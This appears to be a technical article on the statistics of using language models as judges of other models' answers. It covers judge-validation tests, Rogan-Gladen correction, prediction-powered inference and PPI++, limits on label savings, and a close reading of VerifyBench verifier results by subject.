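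They tried the test with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot conversations, and SummEval, where experts rate summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed for colour features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A team that uses one judge for several tasks therefore has to test it on each.

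A judge can pass on ties alone when most items have the same label. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 answers in the earlier example. A judge that accepts everything ties with each expert on the 90 right answers and loses on the 10 wrong ones, so $\rho^f$ is 0.9 and $\rho^h$ is 1. The difference of 0.1 is within the allowance of 0.2 for experts, so the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. If the right answers as a group count as much as the wrong ones, the difference grows to 0.5 and the judge fails.

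The test also requires the same people to label the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but allows more than two annotators. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed group's alpha has to be above 0.56, and there has to be enough data to rule out a lucky result.

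Across 20 datasets and 18 newer models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt on each dataset, but trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. All the judges passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, had independent correct labels that could be used to check the test itself. There, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average annotator, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge answering at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

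Passing either test is only limited evidence that a judge is reliable. The newer test replaces one label in three with the judge's, but teams often let the judge label everything alone. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a single judge can repeat the same mistake on thousands of responses. The tests also don't measure sensitivity or specificity, so a team that wants to correct the judge's scores has to measure those separately.

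### A validation from 2026

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, provide a good example of a judge check within an ordinary research project. They studied how much worse language models perform on financial tasks after developers compress them by storing their weights less precisely or deleting some of the weights. Many compression methods use a small sample of text called calibration data, a term unrelated to calibrating a judge. Ye and colleagues asked whether financial text makes a better sample than general text.

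Three of their ten tasks asked for free-form answers to questions about financial reports and tables. A DeepSeek model compared these answers with the reference, treating equivalent forms such as 0.146 and 14.6% as equal. To check DeepSeek's verdicts, they had Claude Sonnet 5 mark 3,000 of the responses without seeing those verdicts. The two judges agreed on 91.6% of the responses and disagreed on the other 252.

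One author then labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements, following written rules and without seeing the verdicts or which model had produced each response. Disagreements made up half of the labelled responses but only 8.4% of the full 3,000, so Ye and colleagues weighted the two groups by their true frequency. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%.

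Labelling the responses on which the two judges agreed was important. The reported figures imply that the human disagreed with both judges on between 5% and 6% of these responses, or about 5% of all responses. Claude therefore shared more than half of DeepSeek's apparent errors. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 14 responses in the sample.

The validation also shows why kappas from different comparisons can mislead. Ye and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76 between the two judges and 0.83 between DeepSeek and the human, although the raw agreement is almost the same. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 65% in the first comparison and 49% in the second. These figures should be similar, since the weighted sample should represent the same 3,000 responses. The difference may be because the sampled agreements contained a more even mix of accepted and rejected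 answers than the full set did.

The judges had similar overall accuracy, but DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. When Ye and colleagues rescored everything with Claude, absolute scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every statistically significant difference between calibration texts remained significant and kept its direction. Their main conclusions therefore hold with either judge, but the estimate of how often a compressed model answers correctly depends heavily on which judge is used.

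The weakest part of the validation is that one author supplied all the human labels. One person's labels don't show how often another qualified person would have disagreed, or which answers were ambiguous. Hiding the verdicts prevented the author from deliberately favouring a judge, but the author's view of how much rounding to allow could still favour the judge with similar standards. DeepSeek's lead of 1.4 points is about 42 of the 3,000 responses. If the author had decided about 21 of the 252 disagreements differently, the two judges would have tied. A second person's labels for even 100 of these disagreements would have shown whether the lead was reliable.

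### Choosing a judge that errs on the strict side

Ye and colleagues chose DeepSeek partly because it was less likely to accept borderline answers. They argue that this makes their estimates of how much performance financial text restores conservative. The choice probably does keep the absolute scores low, but the argument is less convincing for differences between models. By the formula above, rejecting 15% of right answers shrinks a gap as much as accepting 15% of wrong ones. A strict judge could even make financial text look more beneficial than it is. The financial sample used the same format as the tests, so it may have taught the compressed models to write tidier answers, and a strict judge might reject right answers that are untidy. However, the differences persisted under the more lenient judge, which is some evidence against this.

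Strictness is easier to justify when a rejected item can be replaced. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find the documents they need to make a forecast. Language models wrote the documents in several steps, and LLM judges checked the output of each step. The team first labelled examples from every step by hand, then revised the judges' prompts until their strictness "aligns with or exceeds human baselines". When a judge rejected an output, the system generated new ones until one passed.

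Suppose half of the generated documents are good. A lenient judge that accepts 98% of good documents and 20% of bad ones would produce a collection that is 17% bad. A stricter judge that accepts 70% of good documents and 5% of bad ones would reduce this to 7%, but each accepted document would take about 2.7 attempts instead of 1.7. The extra attempts may be worthwhile for a benchmark that other researchers will use for years.

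A stricter judge helps less on difficult items, because repeated attempts also give bad outputs more chances to pass. If only one document in ten is good, 39% of the documents the stricter judge accepts are bad. Besides using these judges, Tang and colleagues tested whether key facts could be reconstructed from the finished documents, had another AI agent audit the whole collection, and asked human experts to repair the problems it found.

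A strict judge can still reject many correct answers, so a team that wants one should set a minimum specificity and choose the judge with the highest sensitivity among those that meet it. Whether it is more cautious to err towards accepting or rejecting answers depends on the use. In a test of whether a model can help with a dangerous task, a judge that wrongly rejects successful answers makes the model look safer than it is.

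## Correcting a judge's scores with a human-labelled sample

Choosing a strict judge controls the direction of its errors, but the score can still be wrong by an unknown amount. A team that has estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the score with a one-line calculation. The corrected score may not be better than the raw score, or than a score from a few hundred hand-labelled answers alone. That depends on how good the judge is and where the labels came from.

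### From the accepted share to the true share

Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The equation given earlier for the accepted share, here called $p$, then becomes

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, this becomes $p = 0.6\,\theta + 0.3$. A model that gets everything wrong scores 30%, and one that gets everything right scores 90%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy is 75%. The raw score is too high below that point and too low above it.

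Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the corrected score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}, \qquad \text{where } \hat J = \hat q_1 + \hat q_0 - 1.$$

The hats mark quantities estimated from data. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. If the judge accepts 720 of 1,000 answers, the corrected score is (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 70%. This matches the counts, since the judge accepts 630 of the 700 right answers and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, for a total of 720.

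The denominator is Youden's J, so the formula works only if the judge does better than chance. It can also produce impossible values, such as a corrected score of −5% if the same judge accepted only 27% of answers. Lee and colleagues set such values to 0% or 100%, which is reasonable when the result is slightly out of range by chance. A result far out of range is a sign that the error rates don't apply to these answers.

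The correction also works for grades, but it needs the probability of each verdict for each true grade. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale gave an average of 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. The correction reduced this to about 265. A six-point scale requires estimating 30 separate error rates instead of two, so rarely used grades need many more labels.

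### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score combines three estimates, and each would come out differently with another sample. For $n$ judged answers and a calibration set of $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\hat J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}\right].$$

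The first term comes from the limited number of judged answers, and a team can shrink it cheaply by running the judge on more answers. The other two come from uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity, which only more human labels can reduce. Dividing by the square of J makes all three terms larger, here by a factor of 2.8.

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 calibration labels of each kind, the standard error is 4.8 points and the 95% interval is 70% ± 9.4 points. A team that ignored the judge's errors would report 72% ± 2.8 points. That interval contains the true value only because this judge's errors nearly cancel at 70%. For a model with a true accuracy of 30%, the same team would report about 48% ± 3.1 points.

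The simple interval can be too narrow when the calibration set is small. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate, and about two of each to the accepted share. In this example, the interval becomes 61% to 80%. In their simulations, intervals adjusted this way contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between right and wrong answers:

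$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}\; m_1.$$

A team first labels a small pilot set, for example ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates. It then puts more labels on wrong answers if the judge accepts few answers or has a relatively high error rate on wrong ones. In the example, the rule assigns 120 of the 200 labels to right answers and 80 to wrong ones, which narrows the interval only from ±9.4 to ±9.3 points. The rule helps more when accuracy is low. If only 10% of answers are right, the judge accepts 36% of all answers, and the rule assigns 151 labels to wrong ones, which narrows the interval from ±14.4 to ±12.1 points. Assigning 186 labels to wrong answers and 14 to right ones would narrow it to ±11.4. The rule doesn't produce that split, partly because it uses the inflated 36% instead of the true accuracy.

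Choosing the number of wrong answers in advance means labelling extra answers, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has labelled them. If 70% are right, finding 100 wrong answers means labelling about 333. Those 333 labels alone would give the model's accuracy to within 4.9 points. The rule is useful mainly when a team already has a large pool of labelled answers, perhaps from an earlier project, and only needs to run a new judge on some of them.

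### When human labels alone do better

If the team had labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and not used a judge at all, it would know the model's accuracy to within 6.4 points, compared with 9.4 for the corrected judge. Even having the judge score an unlimited number of answers would only narrow the corrected interval to ±8.2 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. They assume unlimited judged answers and a randomly drawn calibration set of the same size as the human-only sample. If sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, the correction is more precise when the true accuracy lies between

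$$\frac12 - \sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}}.$$

No accuracy qualifies unless $q$ is above about 85%. When $q$ is 90%, accuracies from 17% to 83% qualify, and when it is 95%, the range widens to 6% to 94%. Very high and very low accuracies don't qualify because a small human-labelled sample already measures them precisely, while the uncertainty about the judge's errors stays the same.

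They placed seven judges on this map using votes from Chatbot Arena. None qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini qualified. These tests treat each human preference as correct, but some of the judges' apparent errors may reflect differences in taste between people, which even an excellent judge couldn't predict. Judges may therefore qualify more easily on questions with definite answers.

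Correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots in 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, using 10% of the human-labelled comparisons for calibration. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts reproduced the human ranking in 86% of the splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. GPT-4.1 was already ranking the chatbots well, and the correction mostly added noise. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the corrected scores reproduced the human ranking in 75% of the splits, compared with 61% for the raw verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never reproduced the human ranking, but its corrected scores did so in 37% of the splits even with the smaller calibration set.

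### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, they are also direct evidence of the model's accuracy, but the formula does not use this evidence. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that does. They designed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, and tested it on data from fields such as genomics and astronomy.

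For $m$ human-labelled answers and $n$ others that only the judge has marked, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{PP} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(X_j)-Y_j\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the judge's verdict and $Y$ the human label. The first part is the raw score on the unlabelled answers. The second, which they call the rectifier, is the average amount by which the judge overstates the score on the labelled ones. In the running example, 200 random labels would on average include 140 right answers, while the judge accepts 144. The rectifier is 2 points, and 72% becomes 70%.

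The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta_{PP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{m}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{n}}.$$

The first variance is that of the difference between verdict and label, which is small if the judge is usually right. In the example it is 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the labels themselves, and the interval is ±6.2 points, barely narrower than with human labels alone. The method can do worse than human labels alone if the judge is weaker or the model is nearly always right. With the same judge and a model that is 90% accurate, the variance is 0.116 for the difference and 0.09 for the labels.

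A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of right answers among those with human labels. The estimate starts from this share and raises it if the judge accepts a larger share of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones, or lowers it if the judge accepts a smaller share. With $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method. The data determine the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, about 0.52 in the example. The table shows the 95% intervals for a true accuracy of 70%, with 200 randomly chosen human labels in each row.

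| Method | 1,000 judged answers | Unlimited judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.4 points | ±8.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points | ±5.0 points |

This precision requires a stricter condition on the labels. In the basic version, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution. In practice, a team has to draw the labelled answers at random from the ones it wants to score, and do so again for every new model. With Rogan-Gladen, the team can in principle reuse old labels from another model.

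Both methods also need a judge that is independent of the calibration labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that poor predictions only make the result less precise, but predictions that depend on the data used for inference can invalidate it. This is easy to get wrong with LLM judges. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with 200 human labels, then uses the same labels to estimate its error rates, the judge will look better than it is. The team should use some labels to develop the prompt and keep the rest only for the correction.

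### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, PPI++ with unlimited judging makes 200 human labels worth 320. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data, meaning yes/no verdicts and labels on randomly chosen answers and no further model of how the judge behaves on particular prompts. The judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

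$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the judge in the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6.

Their main result is that if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. The gain is limited because the judge's own errors are at least as common as the mistakes it is supposed to find. For example, if the model is wrong on 5% of answers, the judge is wrong on at least 5%.

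Substituting the formula for $\rho^2$ into Lee and colleagues' condition shows that one half is also the value $\rho^2$ must exceed for Rogan-Gladen to beat human labels alone. So when the judge is no better than the model in Dorner and colleagues' sense, Rogan-Gladen with a random calibration set can't beat using the same number of human labels directly, though PPI++ may still help a little.

High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels a team needs. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The judge agrees with the human labels on 90.5% of answers, and its raw score is right on average. But it saves no labels, because the team can only confirm that score by labelling enough answers to measure the model's accuracy directly.

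Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers. On MT-Bench, they replaced experts' preferences with GPT-4's. The largest possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the saving somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

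Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the factor-of-two limit is less of an obstacle when judging is much easier than answering. A judge with half as many errors as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Comparing a response with a reference answer is often much easier than producing the answer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the standard reference-based VerifyBench was 95.8%. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 95.8%, the limit would be about 6.2, and 200 human labels used with the judge could be as informative as more than 1,200 without it. On VerifyBench-Hard its accuracy was 71.8%, and the same assumption gives a limit of only 1.2, so the judge could replace few human labels on these harder answers.

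### Comparing two models with one calibration set

Teams comparing a new model with an old one can save labels by reusing the judge's error rates from the old model, but this can make a wrong answer look certain.

Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case. A judge answers yes/no questions itself, is right on 80% of them, and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Two better models also get that 80% right, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong, for total accuracies of 85% and 95%. The judge marks each of their extra right answers as wrong, so it gives the first model 95% and the second 85%.

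Fiedler studies a more realistic version. In the simulations, one model was 5 points better than the other, and the judge's J for the weaker model was 0.3. The shared correction became less accurate as the gap between the judge's J for the two models grew, and at a gap of 0.3 the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained fairly stable.

The MMLU-Pro comparison of Gemma and Qwen described earlier tested this on real answers. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one without labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals,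 with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, same total number of labels as the shared version | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
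| PPI++, twice as many labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

The shared correction made the biology result much worse. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With Qwen's error rates, the formula treated nearly all the rejected answers from Gemma as wrong, and it put Gemma's accuracy at 24% when the true figure was 77%. If model A's score is corrected with error rates from model B, the resulting error is about

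$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B},$$

where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are A's sensitivity and specificity minus B's. For Gemma in biology this comes to −46 points, which explains most of the actual error.

A shared correction can't fix a wrong ranking either. When both models have the same assumed error rates, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so it gets larger but keeps its direction. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the only labels come from another model. Fiedler shows that an unbiased version would need $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes it the same as Rogan-Gladen.

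Labelling each model's answers separately solves this problem, but the estimates are still noisy. In biology, J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small and uncertain number produced an interval more than 100 points wide. Small calibration sets also produce wide intervals for somewhat better judges. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, J is 0.2. With 50 labels of each kind, its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.39, so a raw gap might need to be multiplied by anything from 2.6 to more than 100.

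PPI++ performed best, but its biology intervals also missed the true difference. An unlucky split of the questions may be part of the reason. When J is close to zero, the PPI++ estimate mostly reflects the model's accuracy on the labelled answers. The estimate for Gemma was about 81% with either judge, compared with 77% on the test questions, so Gemma probably did unusually well on the calibration third.

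Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set, and reporting the difference with its interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against sharing, but sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction showed a clear advantage for Qwen when the models were practically equal. Checking also requires labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labelling.

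These results come from two small models and a difficult task, since the judges had no reference answer. With a reference, J would probably be higher and the errors smaller, but the formula for the error applies in either case.

### Whether the correction survives a change in the data

Lee and colleagues present Rogan-Gladen as more robust than prediction-powered inference to distribution shift, meaning a difference between the calibration data and the new data. Suppose a team calibrates the judge from the running example on a set where 75% of answers are right, then uses it on a set where 50% are right. The judge accepts 75% of the first set and 60% of the second. Because its acceptance rate on the calibration set matches the true rate, prediction-powered inference makes no correction and gives an estimate of 60% for the new set. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%.

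This works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and build it into their simulation, which generates all the verdicts with the same two error rates and changes only the share of right answers. The simulation therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real judges behave this way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that response length, style and type of prompt could change the error rates.

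The assumption is safest when the share of right answers differs because someone deliberately changed it. If a team labels a large random sample and then discards right answers at random until the set is balanced, the kinds of right and wrong answers in the set stay the same on average, and so do the judge's error rates on each.

More often, the share of correct answers changes because the questions are harder or the model is different, and then the kinds of mistakes are likely to change too. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones. If the errors in the calibration set are half obvious and half subtle, its specificity is 70%. On a harder set where three quarters of the errors are subtle, its specificity falls to 60%, even though it catches each kind at the same rate. If the model gets 30% of the harder questions right and the judge accepts 55% of its answers,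 correcting with the old error rates gives a score of 42% instead of 30%. More calibration labels from the easier set would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this error.

Error rates change with the subject and the form of the answer, so using a single pair of rates for a mixed benchmark is risky. Lee and colleagues suggest, as an extension, estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and also offers a version for separate groups. However, every group needs its own labels, and the team must be able to sort answers into groups before knowing whether they are right. The team can sort answers by subject or length, but not by whether their errors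 are obvious or subtle.

Which correction is valid also depends on how the team chose its labelled answers. If they are a random sample of the answers being scored, PPI++ is the most precise of the methods above. If the team chose fixed numbers of right and wrong answers, Rogan-Gladen is suitable. If it chose fixed numbers of answers that the judge accepted and rejected, the measured sensitivity and specificity are distorted, but the share of right answers within each group is not. In the running example, 87.5% of accepted answers and 25% of rejected ones are right. Weighting these figures by the shares of all 1,000 answers that the judge accepted and rejected gives 0.72 × 87.5% + 0.28 × 25%, or 70%.

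A team that wants to reuse old error rates could test them by labelling some of the new answers, but a convincing test needs many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 70% to 60%, the team would need about 350 wrong answers from each of the old and new sets. If 30% of the new answers are wrong, it would have to label nearly 1,200 new answers to find that many, and those labels alone would give the model's accuracy to within 2.6 points. Labelling a smaller random sample of the new answers and combining those labels with the judge's verdicts through PPI++ gives a valid estimate of accuracy without assuming that the error rates have stayed the same.

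## How verifier accuracy changes with the subject area

On cross-domain VerifyBench, the specialised verifier xVerify-9B-C correctly judged 96% of chemistry answers but 83% of mathematics answers. Li and colleagues tested it and 14 other verifiers on the same responses from QwQ-32B. In the least restricted of their four settings, each verifier saw the full response, including the reasoning, and could write up to 4,000 tokens before giving a verdict. The table compares xVerify-9B-C with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, in that setting.

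| Accuracy | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C | 82.78% | 96.18% | 89.96% | 93.98% | 90.86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.39% | 92.61% | 84.34% | 96.99% | 91.11% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers "consistently lead in accuracy", but Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, is slightly more accurate overall. In physics, six of the nine general-purpose models did better than the specialised verifier xVerify-9B-C.

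Qwen3-14B's overall lead is only about eight answers, and it depends on how much each subject counts. If all four subjects count equally, xVerify-9B-C leads by 90.7% to 89.8%. xVerify-9B-C is well ahead in biology, but the published overall figures give biology much less weight than the other subjects, apparently because the biology results cover only about 249 answers.

### Working out the counts behind the percentages

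That number is calculated from the published tables, since Li and colleagues don't state it. Besides accuracy, the tables give each verifier's recall (sensitivity), which is the number of correct answers it accepted divided by the total number of correct answers. Both counts must be whole numbers. In biology, for example, one verifier's recall is 90.18%, or 101/112, and the other 14 recall figures are also whole numbers of 112ths, which is consistent with 112 correct answers. The total number of answers can be worked out from the accuracies in the same way. A few accuracies don't fit exactly, perhaps because some verifiers occasionally failed to produce a valid verdict.

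With both counts, it is possible to calculate specificity, which the tables leave out.

| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 999 | 995 | 249 | 997 |
| Correct answers | 362 (36%) | 343 (34%) | 112 (45%) | 876 (88%) |
| Accuracy of the best constant verdict | 63.8% | 65.5% | 55.0% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-9B-C: sensitivity | 65% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| xVerify-9B-C: specificity | 93% | 96% | 88% | 88% |
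| Qwen3-14B: sensitivity | 80% | 96% | 93% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B: specificity | 88% | 91% | 77% | 86% |

The base rates explain part of the variation in accuracy. QwQ-32B answered 87.9% of the physics questions correctly, so a verifier that accepted every physics answer would score 87.9%. xVerify-9B-C scores 93.98%, only six points higher. In chemistry, the best constant verdict is to reject every answer, and xVerify-9B-C scores 31 points higher than that. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the base rate. By that measure, xVerify-9B-C scores 96% in chemistry, 91% in physics, 90% in biology and 79% in mathematics. This nearly closes the gap between physics and biology, but mathematics is still far behind.

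When most answers are correct, accuracy can also favor a verifier that accepts more of the wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another general-purpose model, scores 96.59% accuracy in physics, well above xVerify-9B-C's score. It accepted 871 of the 876 correct answers, compared with 831 for xVerify-9B-C, but it also accepted 29 of the 121 wrong ones, compared with 15. For a team mainly worried about wrong answers being accepted, xVerify-9B-C is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

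Li and colleagues describe low recall as a general weakness of specialised verifiers. For xVerify-9B-C, the weakness is almost entirely in mathematics, where it rejected 127 of 362 correct answers (35%), compared with 7% or less in the other three subjects. The difference is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in mathematics is about 60% to 70%. Its specificity in physics is less certain, with an interval of about 81% to 92%, because it was tested on only 121 wrong physics answers.

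The biology counts don't fit the description of the benchmark. Li and colleagues report 3,989 labelled responses, about 1,000 per subject, of which 45% are correct. The reconstructed counts add up to 3,240, of which 52% are correct. This could be because the results cover only a quarter of the biology responses. But if the 45% is right for the full benchmark, only about 100 of the roughly 750 missing biology responses can be correct, or about 14%, compared with 45% of the scored ones. Either the scored quarter is unusual or one of the published figures is wrong, and in both cases the biology results are the least reliable of the four subjects.

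### Recall figures that changed places

The recall figures contain a clearer error. Li and colleagues publish one table for verdicts of up to 4,000 tokens and another for verdicts of up to eight tokens, both based on full responses. The recall figures for the smallest xVerify model, xVerify-0.5B-I, in each table are the same as those for the largest, xVerify-9B-C, in the other. In mathematics, for example, the short-verdict table gives 64.92% for the small model and 54.14% for the large one, and the long-verdict table gives the reverse.

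Only the long-verdict version of the figures is possible. In the short-verdict table, xVerify-9B-C has a physics accuracy of 93.78%, or 935 right verdicts, and a recall of 92.81%, or 813 correct answers accepted. The other 122 right verdicts would have to be rejections of wrong answers, but there are only 121 wrong answers.

Anyone who corrects scores with the exchanged recall figures would treat xVerify-9B-C as a much stricter verifier than it is, because it would appear to catch 99% of wrong mathematics answers and miss nearly half of the correct ones.

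The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are even further apart. Its accuracy in physics is 86.66% in both tables, slightly worse than accepting every answer. Its recall in the long-verdict table, 86.64%, implies that it rejected 105 of the 121 wrong answers and is a reasonable verifier, while the 98.17% in the short-verdict table implies that it rejected only four and is nearly useless. The model gives its verdict directly, so a higher token limit shouldn't change its behaviour much. The long-verdict figures are probably right, because adding up the accepted answers in each subject reproduces the overall recall in that table but not in the other. If so, Li and colleagues are wrong to use this model as an example of general-purpose models accepting more varied answers. They cite its recall in mathematics as 91.99%, but the long-verdict table gives 47.51%.

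### Using one subject's error rates in another

The chemistry and mathematics answers are both short and technical, the same model wrote all the responses, and about a third are correct in each subject. A team that had calibrated xVerify-9B-C on the chemistry answers might therefore reasonably expect the verifier's error rates to hold for mathematics.

The verifier accepted 235 right and 45 wrong mathematics answers, or 28.0% of the total. In chemistry it accepted 96.5% of the right answers and 4.0% of the wrong ones. Putting these rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

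$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.280-0.040}{0.965-0.040} \approx 0.26.$$

QwQ-32B's true accuracy in mathematics was 36%, so the corrected score is ten points too low and even less accurate than the raw score. The usual 95% interval would be about 26% ± 3 points, which does not reveal the error because it reflects only the size of the samples. The reverse mistake, correcting the chemistry score with mathematics error rates, gives 50% when the true accuracy is 34%.

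Uncorrected scores are misleading too. QwQ-32B actually did slightly better in mathematics than in chemistry, but the verifier's raw scores are 28% for mathematics and 36% for chemistry. Someone using these scores to find the model's weakest subject would pick the wrong one.

Pooling the calibration data from all four subjects helps only with the overall score. Across the benchmark, xVerify-9B-C accepted 88.7% of correct answers and 6.7% of wrong ones. The last column uses those two rates to correct each subject's score.

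| Subject | True accuracy | Raw score | Corrected with pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36.2% | 28.0% | 26.1% |
| Chemistry | 34.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Biology | 45.0% | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| Physics | 87.9% | 84.9% | 95.4% |
| All answers | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.3% |

The correction gives exactly the right score for the benchmark as a whole, because the pooled rates come from the same answers. It gives the wrong score for every individual subject, and in every subject except chemistry the corrected score is less accurate than the uncorrected one. A team that checked only the total would conclude that the correction worked. The corrected total would also be wrong if the next test had a different mix of subjects.

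The remedy is to calibrate the verifier separately in each subject, which takes many expert labels. Measuring a sensitivity of 65% to within five points requires about 350 correct answers, so if 36% of the answers are correct, experts have to label nearly 1,000. In physics, wrong answers are scarcer than correct ones, so measuring specificity with the same precision would take almost 1,400 labels.

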